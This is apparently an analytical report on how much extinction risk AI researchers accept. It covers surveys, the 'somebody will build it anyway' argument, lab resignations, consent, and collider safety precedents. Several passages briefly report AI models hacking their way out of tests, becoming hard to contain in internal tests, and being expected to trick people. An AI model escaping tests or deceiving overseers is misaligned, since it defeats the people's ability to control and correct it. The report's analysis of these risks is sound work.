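|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Machines that outdo people at every task turn out extremely badly | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

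In the first row, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. In the second row, the median is 10% for extinction caused by losing control of AI, against 5% for extinction from AI by any route. The first can't be more probable than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. No one contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version of the question, but the gap suggests that adding a few words about losing control can double the typical answer.

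It is also unclear how much of any figure refers to human extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who led the survey, accepts that the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in about other disasters. Someone who would accept permanent rule by a kindly AI, but not the death of every human, cannot express that in a single number.

### Wanting speed and seeing danger

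Grace and her colleagues also asked a question closer to people's values, about what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they could not justify a faster pace by saying that a competitor would otherwise pull ahead. Only 4.8% chose much slower progress, 29.9% somewhat slower, 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% somewhat faster and 15.6% much faster.

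Neither version of the paper includes a cross-tabulation of these results with the extinction figures, which would count how the same people answered both questions. Without one, the results can't show whether many researchers see a real chance of disaster and want to hurry anyway.

In the published totals, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad long-run outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and 65.3% of those asked about speed chose the current speed or something faster. These shares add up to 123%, so a rough minimum of 23% gave both answers, if the people asked about speed were typical of the rest. The share who wanted faster progress and the share who saw at least a 5% risk add up to only 96%, so it is possible that nobody belonged to both groups.

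At least a fifth of these researchers, then, saw a one in twenty chance of something like extinction and were not hoping for a slowdown. This does not mean they accepted the risk. The combined forecast in 2023 was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, so a respondent could easily have thought that the speed of the next five years would make little difference to the danger. Others may have thought the current speed was the safest. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone with a spreadsheet could replace my rough minimum with the true figure.

 

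### Who answered, and when

Only 655 people answered one of the extinction questions because the organisers showed most questions to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey short. Critics often complain that most people skipped these questions, but on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it.

The 85% who never took part are a more serious worry. AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress and paying respondents $50. It also looked up a sample of people who hadn't responded, and found that researchers in industry had been 61% as likely as average to take part, and those with at least 1,000 citations 69% as likely. These differences probably had little effect on the forecasts, because the median in both industry and academia was 5%.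 They could matter much more for attitudes to extinction, since the most striking remarks about replacing humanity come from people in or near AI companies.

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. In 2025 O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a survey of about 4,250 AI researchers, about 1.5 times as many as AI Impacts had. By AI Impacts' account, only 4% of the people the UCL team contacted responded, and the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts was comparing a rival's work with its own, but a response rate that low leaves a lot of room for distortion. Suppose 5% of researchers hold some unusual view, and 8% of them respond, compared with 4% of everyone else. The view would then appear in 9.5% of the answers, nearly twice its true share.

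The 2023 answers are also out of date. Respondents thought it would take about 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Three years after the survey, in November 2026, Anthropic's models proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz reported. AI researchers have evidently forecast their own field poorly, and many would presumably answer differently about extinction now. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark for those of 241 language models.

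### What people leave out of "doom"

Forecasts vary widely depending on which experts are asked. Müller and Bostrom put a similar question to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 people responded. The average probability given for an existential catastrophe was 24% among attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% among those from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 8% among the most cited AI authors, and 6% among members of the Greek AI association. In a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers that Grace and colleagues cite, the median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

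People who work on preventing such disasters are at the high end of the range. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in that field, all due to attend the same summit, gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The high median is unsurprising, since most people in this group chose their careers because they were worried about these risks.

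The respondents' comments are more useful here than their average answer. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future in which people deliberately empower a successor species that keeps many of our values.

That second comment points to a difficulty with every survey of p(doom). Respondents may not count a loss of control as "disempowerment" if they would welcome it. A researcher who is sure that humanity will hand the world to machines, and is delighted about it, can truthfully answer 1% if he doesn't regard this as disempowerment. His answer would reflect his values as well as his forecast, but readers would think he expects humans to stay in control.

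### Two camps, and a missing third

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is much smaller but more informative about why some researchers want to move fast. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI. They also said when people should build AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible.

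Field found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that will have no goals of its own and its owners can always switch off, and thinks talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other expects advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The first group tended to want AGI sooner. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents who wanted AGI soon rated their agreement with "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" at 3.4 on average, while those who would never build it averaged 1.8.

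This suggests that most researchers who favour speed do so because they see little danger, as LeCun does. Someone who accepted a large risk for the sake of discovery would appear in Field's data as both frightened and in favour of rapid development. The data may well include a few such people, but averages would hide them, and the numbers are tiny. Field reports a figure of 36 for industry professionals who preferred rapid development. This is presumably a percentage, since only about 18 respondents worked in industry, and would mean six or seven people.

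The survey could hardly have found a third camp anyway, because none of its nine statements was that AI is dangerous but worth the risk, or that machines should inherit the world. The closest was that some current or future AIs may have a welfare of their own that we should care about. Fifty-seven percent of respondents agreed, and whether they agreed had little to do with their other beliefs. Successionists need that premise, but so does anyone who simply wants people to treat conscious machines decently.

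### What interviews add

Field based the survey's nine statements on interviews by Vael Gates, who in 2022 presented about 100 AI experts with standard arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe and asked what they thought. Field went through 42 of these interviews, used the language model Claude to pull out the main objections and replies, and turned the leading ones into statements.

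The list includes no statement from experts that they would accept the danger, which is modest evidence that few of them told Gates so. But a reply that only two or three people gave would not have made the top nine. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT, when it was easier to dismiss the danger as remote, and people who thought the risk was imaginary had no need to say whether they would take it.

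Interviews are better for finding out what people mean than for measuring how many hold a view. When a researcher says he would be fine with AI replacing humanity, an interviewer can ask whether he is picturing a slow change over centuries or the death of his own children, a difference that a ticked box on a questionnaire would not show.

### The 5 to 10% estimate

One informal estimate is that 5 to 10% of people in AI would find it acceptable or good for machines to replace humanity. It is based on one person's memory of conversations. It may be about right, but such conversations can't establish a rate, even if the person recalling them is honest and well connected.

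If only 2% of people in AI held the view, but they were three times as likely as their colleagues to talk about humanity's long-term future, they would make up nearly 6% of the people who discuss it. If 10% held the view and half of them kept it to themselves, a listener would hear it from 5%. The listener would get nearly the same impression in both cases, though the true share is five times as large in the second.

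Memory also distorts informal estimates of how many researchers hold this view, because people remember a cheerful remark about the end of humanity more easily than fifty conversations about graphics chips. The category "acceptable" is loose too, and could cover someone who longs for machine successors, someone who expects them and is indifferent, and someone who was joking. Even in a perfectly random sample, if 7 out of 100 researchers endorsed replacement, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

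The verbal estimates are also imprecise. Jaron Lanier said that few people believe this, while Geoffrey Miller wrote of a "significant minority". Both descriptions could fit a true figure of 5%.

### Asking the question directly

Müller and Bostrom, Grace and colleagues, and Field all asked what respondents expected of AI. Grace and colleagues also asked what speed of progress respondents would prefer, and Field asked when people should build AGI. None of them reports asking researchers for the highest risk of extinction they would tolerate in return for a particular benefit. Their results therefore can't show how many researchers have a limit like Aaronson's 2%, or what they would want in exchange. A survey designed to find out might include questions like these:

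1. If somebody builds a superintelligence in the next ten years, what is the probability that every human being dies as a result?
2. Suppose that nobody else will build one if you decide against it, and that if it doesn't kill everyone it will certainly answer the deepest questions of science. What is the highest probability of everyone's death at which you would go ahead? You may answer zero.
3. Suppose you could have the same benefit 50 years later at a tenth of the risk. Would you wait?
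4. Suppose that machines kill all humans, and that the machines are conscious and flourish. Is that better or worse than a future without superintelligence, or about as good?
5. Would your last answer change if people had died out by choosing not to have children?

The first question concerns only literal death, so respondents can't leave out a future they like. The second removes competition as a motive. It should randomly offer some respondents scientific answers and others a cure for ageing. If people would risk much more for the cure, that would suggest the hope of escaping death is the stronger motive. Comparing each person's first two answers would also identify the researchers this subject concerns, who think the danger is substantial and would go ahead anyway.

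The survey's answer format needs as much care as its wording. In one study that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Tolerated risks are at least as unfamiliar as forecasts, so half the respondents should answer in percentages and half in odds. If the two halves disagree wildly, nobody should quote either figure. The survey also should not open with an argument. At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, the audience's median forecast rose from 50% to 70% in about an hour, although none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

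Some researchers would be reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they could accept the end of humanity. One remedy is to have each respondent toss a coin in private, say "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't reveal the respondent's view. If 53% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other three from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 6%. The coin tosses also make the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that 6% would be about six points, and reducing it to two points would take nearly 10,000 people, more than three times as many as answered the AI Impacts survey.

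Those people would also have to include employees of companies that publish little. Lists of published authors miss them, and industry researchers were the least likely to respond to AI Impacts' invitation. The companies could circulate the questions to their own staff. An easier first step would be to test the wording on an existing panel. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys leading AI scientists, people in industry, economists and skilled forecasters every month, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel is not a random sample, but it could at least show whether people give the same answer when asked again three months later.

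## Competition and inevitability as rival explanations

AI researchers' conduct may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk they will tolerate, though without such a survey it is the obvious place to look. Some of them work on a technology they think could kill everyone. Many of these researchers say they do it because somebody else will build superintelligence if they don't, and they don't mention wonder, long life or machine successors. If that is their real reason, they may be carrying on even though they would tolerate almost no risk.

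### The argument and where it fails

The argument from inevitability has three steps:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not I take part.
2. My taking part therefore adds little to the danger.
3. If I am more careful than the people who would otherwise get there first, my taking part reduces it.

Anyone who accepts these steps should compare the probability of catastrophe if they take part with the probability if they stay out, and count only the difference as the risk they are accepting. A researcher who expects a 20% chance of extinction if she stays out and 19.9% if she joins can join with a clear conscience, even if she would not accept a one-in-a-million risk of extinction for any amount of knowledge.

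Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, could each build a superintelligence. Alder's managers think their own system would have a 10% chance of killing everyone and Birch's a 30% chance. If Alder stays out, Birch builds alone and the risk is 30%. If Alder enters and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk is the average, 20%. By their own estimate, Alder's managers would cut the risk by ten points by entering, so they could have a reason to enter even if they wanted nothing that superintelligence could bring.

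This assumes that Alder's entry doesn't make anyone hurry. If each company skips tests to stay ahead, and this adds five points to the danger of either system, the risk with both in the race is 25%, so entering still helps. If hurry adds 15 points, the risk is 35% and Alder has made things worse. Let *q* be the chance that the careful company finishes first, *c* and *u* the risks from the careful and careless systems, and *s* the risk that hurry adds. Entering lowers the danger only if

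*s* < *q*(*u* − *c*),

which in this example means less than ten points.

Birch's managers may be making the same calculation, believing that *they* are the careful ones. Suppose the companies are equally careful, and either system would carry a 20% risk if its makers took their time and 25% if they hurried. Whichever company joined second then raised the risk from 20% to 25%, though both sets of managers believe that by joining they lowered it from 30% to 25%. If neither had joined, and nobody else could build a superintelligence, there would have been no risk. Each company's entry also made the first step of the argument true for the other.

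People in a race are prone to this mistake. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help to justify pushing ahead. In the formula, paranoia about a rival makes people overestimate *u*.

The third step also assumes it matters who finishes first. If Alder wins and Birch finishes a year later anyway, humanity has to survive both systems. Even without any hurry, the chance that at least one kills everyone is 37% (1 − 0.9 × 0.7), which is worse than if Alder had stayed out. Goedecke explains that many researchers don't expect this because they think the first AI able to improve itself would get so far ahead that it could stop every other project, by hacking, persuasion or even drone strikes. On this view, somebody who thinks they can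 align a superintelligence might be obliged to try to build it first. But then the careful builder must intend to stop everyone else, or at least to protect people from their systems, which is a much bigger task than building carefully.

### How the careful builders multiplied

OpenAI began with this argument. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocating safety would not be enough.

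In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, which has since presented itself as the more responsible company, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic describes its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. He has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen even without him, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. This differs from the reason suggested by his remark on the 2025 livestream about wanting to be alive to see it, but he may well hold both.

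Each of these founders could truthfully say that somebody else was already building AI. Together they gave Google three more serious rivals, and Google hurried out its own chatbot within months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT. Warnings about extinction also contributed. Altman has said that Yudkowsky "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". The founders can reply that careful companies also publish safety research that their competitors adopt, which makes everyone's systems safer. Nobody can test which effect was larger, but the example of Alder and Birch shows that good intentions don't settle the question.

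Geoffrey Hinton made a more modest claim in 2023 when he offered what he called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. This uses only the first two steps of the argument, since he didn't say that he had made AI safer. It also leaves out timing. If others would have made the same discoveries ten years later, his work gave the world ten fewer years to prepare. Hinton seems to admit that the claim doesn't justify much by calling it an excuse, and he had already said in 2015 that the prospect of discovery really drew him.

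Competition explains why people keep working on AI much better than it explains why they started. When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, hardly anyone else was trying to build human-level AI, so they needed some other reason. A researcher who joins an AI company today may need no reason besides competition.

### Inevitable for one company

The first step of the argument is fairly convincing for any one developer. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. They estimate that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, they think the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. A single company that stopped would presumably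 gain less time than either.

Scher and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to the companies'. They call the situation a collective action problem, in which each developer has reason to continue though all might be better off if everyone stopped. They therefore propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing power used to train AI, restrict research towards superintelligence, and track chips so that each side could check on the other. They concede that the political will for this doesn't yet exist. But even if each company is right that "somebody will build it anyway" if it stops, governments acting together might still be able to prevent that.

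Someone who builds AI only because others will should want an enforceable way to stop everyone, and the greater they think the risk is, the more they should want it. Carlsmith took this position when he joined Anthropic. A person who justifies their job by saying that others will build AI anyway, but opposes any plan that would stop the others, probably has another reason for wanting to build superintelligence.

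### Money, status and a career

Money could explain the same conduct. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists pressure from shareholders, investors and bosses to build fast, and says planned share sales could increase that pressure. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing for a sale that could value the company at close to $2 trillion, so any employee with shares had a strong reason to stay for a few more months.

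A selfish researcher can stay in a job for the money without being reckless about their own safety. Suppose one researcher's departure would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. For the researcher, that is about the risk of dying on a 250-mile drive, and hardly anyone would give up a fortune to avoid it. Across eight billion people, the same risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. An observer can't tell from the decision to stay whether the researcher is ignoring those deaths or believes that leaving would make no difference.

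Status and habit are harder to measure. Researchers who have spent ten years learning to train neural networks would, if they quit, have to start again in a field where people may never have heard of them. They would also leave their friends and the most interesting problems they know. All these motives make the argument from inevitability more attractive, because it lets researchers keep doing what they already wanted to do. The argument could still be correct, but their stake in it is a reason to check each step more carefully than they are likely to.

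### The September resignation

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In an extract published by Calcalist, he wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but didn't trust any competitor to behave responsibly, and so concluded that "they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

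If Coxon is right, neither group is trading human survival for discovery or wonder, because many at OpenAI haven't really taken in the risk and the people at Anthropic think they are reducing it. Gary Marcus, who calls talk of human extinction by 2030 absurd, defends Coxon against false stories about his career (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026). He also accepts that Coxon can probably describe thinking that is common, though not universal, at the two companies. But Coxon had been at Anthropic, the company that matters more here, for only four months, so he knew it much less well than OpenAI.

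Coxon's colleague Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he added, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Marks did not say whether commercial pressure or fear of competitors was stronger. None of the three mentioned curiosity, longer life or succession in the passages quoted.

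Evan Hubinger, who put the risk above 10%, agreed with Coxon but stayed. Stanciuc describes the two men as reaching different conclusions about whether the reasoning about competitors was good enough to keep working under. But their jobs also differed. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, while Hubinger leads research on how to align them. Hubinger could refuse to accept any risk and still think his work made catastrophe less likely. An alignment researcher's decision to stay is therefore weaker evidence of how much risk they accept than a pretraining researcher's, although alignment work also helps companies sell their models and keep operating.

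Coxon's departure doesn't show how much risk he would tolerate either. He suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, and objected to private companies making such decisions. He asked his former colleagues whether they should carry on because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Under different conditions he might accept some risk, perhaps a substantial one.

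He did show he was willing to lose money. Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and he left after four. Mills reports that he kept his shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company just as sharply. The sacrifice makes it hard to dismiss his fear as a sales pitch. People who stay can't offer similar evidence, because their pay, friends, love of the work and hope of doing good all give them reasons to remain.

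### Joining, signing and agreeing

The same week, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee. Axios reports that he expects people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence if they build one before they have better ways to align it. He presumably joined to make that less likely, so his decision is almost no evidence of how much danger he would accept for a reward.

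In July, before either man's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatures and Nolan more than 1,300. The signers included Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has since said that he favours binding rules to slow all the companies down. This is the best evidence that competition motivates many of these people, because they asked for a limit on their own companies as well as their rivals. The evidence is still limited, because signing carries little risk for employees whose bosses have also signed, and people who want tools for slowing down may not agree on when to use them.

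Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The day before, he had published an essay that called for pacing AI progress but not halting it. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) objects that this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was too harsh even at the time, because both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken steps to pause training while they investigated models that had hacked their way out of tests. But on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. A pause that costs a company money is better evidence of its priorities than anything its chief executive says, but neither company had paused for long.

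### What employees feared in November

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with the debates spoke to the reporter. They said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new ones. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

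Two dozen sources establish that the fear is real and fairly widespread, but they can't show what share of employees feel it. The fear is also about releasing unsafe models, and a model can be unsafe without threatening humanity, for example by helping criminals hack banks. Still, the report makes it harder to say that people stay because they haven't noticed the danger.

Some of the employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and some thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. The second concern is different because an executive who doesn't see a danger isn't knowingly accepting it. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and cited delays to a recent model's pretraining that were meant to improve security.

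The employees were also debating whether to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. That choice would partly test the commercial explanation, because a company that never released its best model would give up a great deal of revenue, though it could still sell what the model produced. Keeping models internal wouldn't show whether curiosity or competition mattered more, because the company's researchers could still make discoveries and keep up with their rivals. Anthropic also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

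### Telling the motives apart

What people do can rule out a few motives, but it seldom identifies one. Someone who gives up a fortune to leave probably wasn't there only for the money. Someone who stays could have any of the motives in this report, and most people who stay probably have several. It is therefore more useful to ask what they would do if one motive disappeared than to ask which one they have. The table gives the response that would best serve each motive if it were the only one.

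| Main motive | If governments could enforce a worldwide pause | If a careful rival were far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Support it | Stop racing, or help the rival |
| Money or status | Oppose it | Keep racing |
| Curiosity | Accept a delay, but not a permanent ban | Let the rival find the answers |
| Hope of escaping death | Accept only a short delay | Help whoever can finish soonest |
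| Succession | Accept it if it would produce better successors | Help, unless the rival means to keep AI under human control |

Curious people who want to make the discoveries themselves, or be present when they are made, would behave more like people who want status. Expressing support for a pause carries little risk while no government is about to impose one. It would be more informative to see whether the companies lobbied for or against a treaty that was close to agreement.

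Smaller tests are possible now. If money keeps people in their jobs, resignations over safety should cluster just after shares vest, which companies could check against their records. Mills notes that earlier researchers who quit over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested, though losing faith in an employer may also take years. A company could also offer its pretraining staff the same pay to work on safety and see how many accepted. Those who refused would not be staying in pretraining for the salary, and few could say they were there mainly to make AI safer.

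OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The promise is a test of OpenAI's motives, since a company that entered the race only because its rivals were careless would have every reason to keep it.

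## Who may accept such a risk for everyone

OpenAI's promise would help settle which company builds AGI first, but people outside the companies would still have no say in whether anyone builds it. This objection applies whether the motive is curiosity, the hope of escaping death or the wish for machine successors. A scientist may risk her own life for an answer, and a dying man may risk his for a cure. But a superintelligence that went wrong would also kill people who wanted neither, and nobody has asked them. Successionists have even less to offer these people, since the benefit would go to machines.

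### A taxi at a lifting bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger refuses. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5, and notes that the driver at least asked. OpenAI released the model the next day. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that the decision was a good one, because a gamble with a 1% chance of disaster usually ends well.

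The comparison is a little unfair to people who want superintelligence for its medicine, because a gain of five minutes is trivial. Bostrom would say that the passengers are dying and the taxi is taking them to hospital. Some of them might then tell the driver to jump. But the driver would still have to ask, and could not jump just because one passenger said to if the others objected.

In medicine, informed consent means that a doctor explains the risks and the patient may refuse. Häggström concludes that this rule doesn't carry over well to projects that affect a whole society. If everyone had a veto, one person could block any large project, and technical progress would stop. If some people had no veto, they would face the risk without having agreed to it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to calling that informed consent. Häggström instead asks for collective consent through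 democratic elections, with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who understand it, and says that we have none of this at present.

In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström loosely describes the earlier paper as insisting on informed consent. But his demand for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population is much the same, and he thinks requiring everyone's agreement would be "a bit much" even for him. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which he finds shockingly elitist. Bostrom's paper works out what would be good for people, as a doctor might before speaking to a patient. That calculation is reasonable, but it doesn't give anyone permission to accept the risk on other people's behalf.

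If 60% of the world voted to accept a 5% risk of extinction, the other 40%, about 3.2 billion people, would face it against their will, with an expected 160 million deaths among them. Democracies let majorities impose risks, when they set speed limits for example, but the losing side can campaign to change the limit at the next election, which would be impossible after extinction. Roughly three in ten people are also too young to vote, and they have the most years to lose.

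Voters would also need to know how many gambles they were approving. Häggström points out that a company that accepts a 2% risk for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and so would its rivals. If each release carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them (0.98³⁵ is about 0.49). A limit like Aaronson's is therefore safer if it covers the whole project rather than each release.

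### Vetoes, delays and car journeys

Häggström concedes that requiring unanimous consent would forbid almost everything. This defeats the case for giving everyone a veto, but it doesn't follow that a few executives may decide for everybody. A national parliament's vote would fall far short of unanimity but still come much closer to it than a company board's decision.

A pause would also lead to deaths. The 170,000 people who die each day haven't agreed to one, and some would gladly have taken the gamble. This reply is harder to answer, because no available choice has everyone's consent. But refusing someone a rescue that endangers other people is different from endangering those people yourself. A dying man may volunteer for an untested drug, but he may not put it in the water supply, even if it is his only hope and would probably do his neighbours good.

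Another reply is that people impose risks on each other all the time. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker notes that drivers may run somebody over, that anyone who talks to a friend may pass on the flu, and that a person who plays outside might catch a disease that goes on to wipe out humanity. He concludes that putting others at risk can't settle the argument by itself, and that people have to discuss the numbers.

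He is right, but the numbers don't support his case. By the estimate used earlier, driving 250 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. A 1% risk of extinction gives every person on Earth the same risk of death as driving 2.5 million miles, or about a hundred times round the planet. Most road users also benefit from the system they take part in, which has licences, speed limits and compulsory insurance. After extinction, nobody would be left to compensate the victims or learn from what happened.

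A commenter on Häggström's reply to Bostrom said that Häggström had misjudged ordinary people. The commenter would "absolutely accept" a 1% risk, and would seriously consider 20%, in return for good thousand-year lives for everyone, now and in future. The commenter added that most decisions in history were made without consent or voting. That is true, and many of the people affected had good reason to resent it. Häggström answered that people should at least be asked for permission "before we set the world on fire". The commenter didn't disagree, and thought that AGI, like an operation, should generally wait until it was safe.

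### Bengio's proposed crime

Yoshua Bengio would use the criminal law. In an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely, he said he feared that someone would build machines that were superior to us and followed their own wishes instead of ours. He thought this "should be criminalized, like we criminalize cloning of humans". He also told CNBC that an elite fringe in the technology industry wants AI to replace people, according to Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who’s going to control that power?*

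Cloning is a useful comparison because many countries banned human cloning before anyone had managed it. A ban also takes the decision away from companies and their customers, who might accept a risk that falls mostly on others.

Bengio's proposal applies most clearly to successionists, since they would build such machines on purpose. It applies less clearly to a company that tries to make its AI obedient and fails, which is how most people who expect a catastrophe think it would happen. To cover such companies, a law would have to punish recklessness as well as intent, as laws against dangerous driving do. A court would then have to decide how much risk is reckless.

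### Strange matter, black holes and cosmic rays

Physicists faced a similar question when they built particle colliders, which smash tiny pieces of matter together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. Some people feared that it would destroy the Earth.

The feared disaster that physicists studied most closely involved strange matter. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain many of a third kind, and a small lump of it is called a strangelet. A negatively charged strangelet would attract ordinary nuclei, which are positive, and might absorb them and grow until it had consumed the planet.

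In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues list four conditions for a collider to cause a disaster by making strange matter. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) must last long enough to do harm, their most stable form must be negatively charged, and the collider must be able to make them. The physicists thought each condition unlikely. Theory suggests, for example, that strangelets fall apart and that they would be positively charged and therefore harmless.

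They also relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with matter throughout the universe for billions of years. Energetic iron nuclei strike iron nuclei on the Moon about 60 billion times a second, or some 10²⁸ times over the Moon's lifetime, compared with about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions planned for RHIC. Despite these collisions, the Moon hasn't turned into strange matter. Stars also explode less often than they would if dangerous strangelets regularly fell into them.

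Black holes drew more attention when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Some theories with extra dimensions of space allow a collision there to make a microscopic black hole, which might sink into the Earth and grow. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, expected any such black hole to evaporate almost at once, through a process that Stephen Hawking predicted but nobody has directly observed. Their second argument doesn't depend on evaporation. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors, so the Earth has already been through the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC experiments.

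The comparison is imperfect because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made at the LHC could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues reply that an electrically charged hole made by a cosmic ray would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun anyway. A neutral one would have stopped inside a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser, and astronomers can see that these stars have survived. This is a strong case because the LHC would be dangerous only if several well-tested parts of physics were wrong in just the right way.

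### A hundred and twenty deaths

Adrian Kent, who traced Compton's three-in-a-million threshold, had no quarrel with the physicists' theories. He objected to what they said about the risk. One group, Dar and colleagues, had used the rate of exploding stars to show that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth over ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. They called this a safe and stringent limit. Kent multiplied it by the population of the time:

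2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ people = 120 expected deaths.

He argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. In his view, a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad, so that limit alone could not be reassuring. The most cautious limit that Jaffe and colleagues had drawn from the Moon was 10⁻⁵, which allows for 60,000 expected deaths. For expected deaths to be below one, the chance of catastrophe would have to be under about one in six billion.

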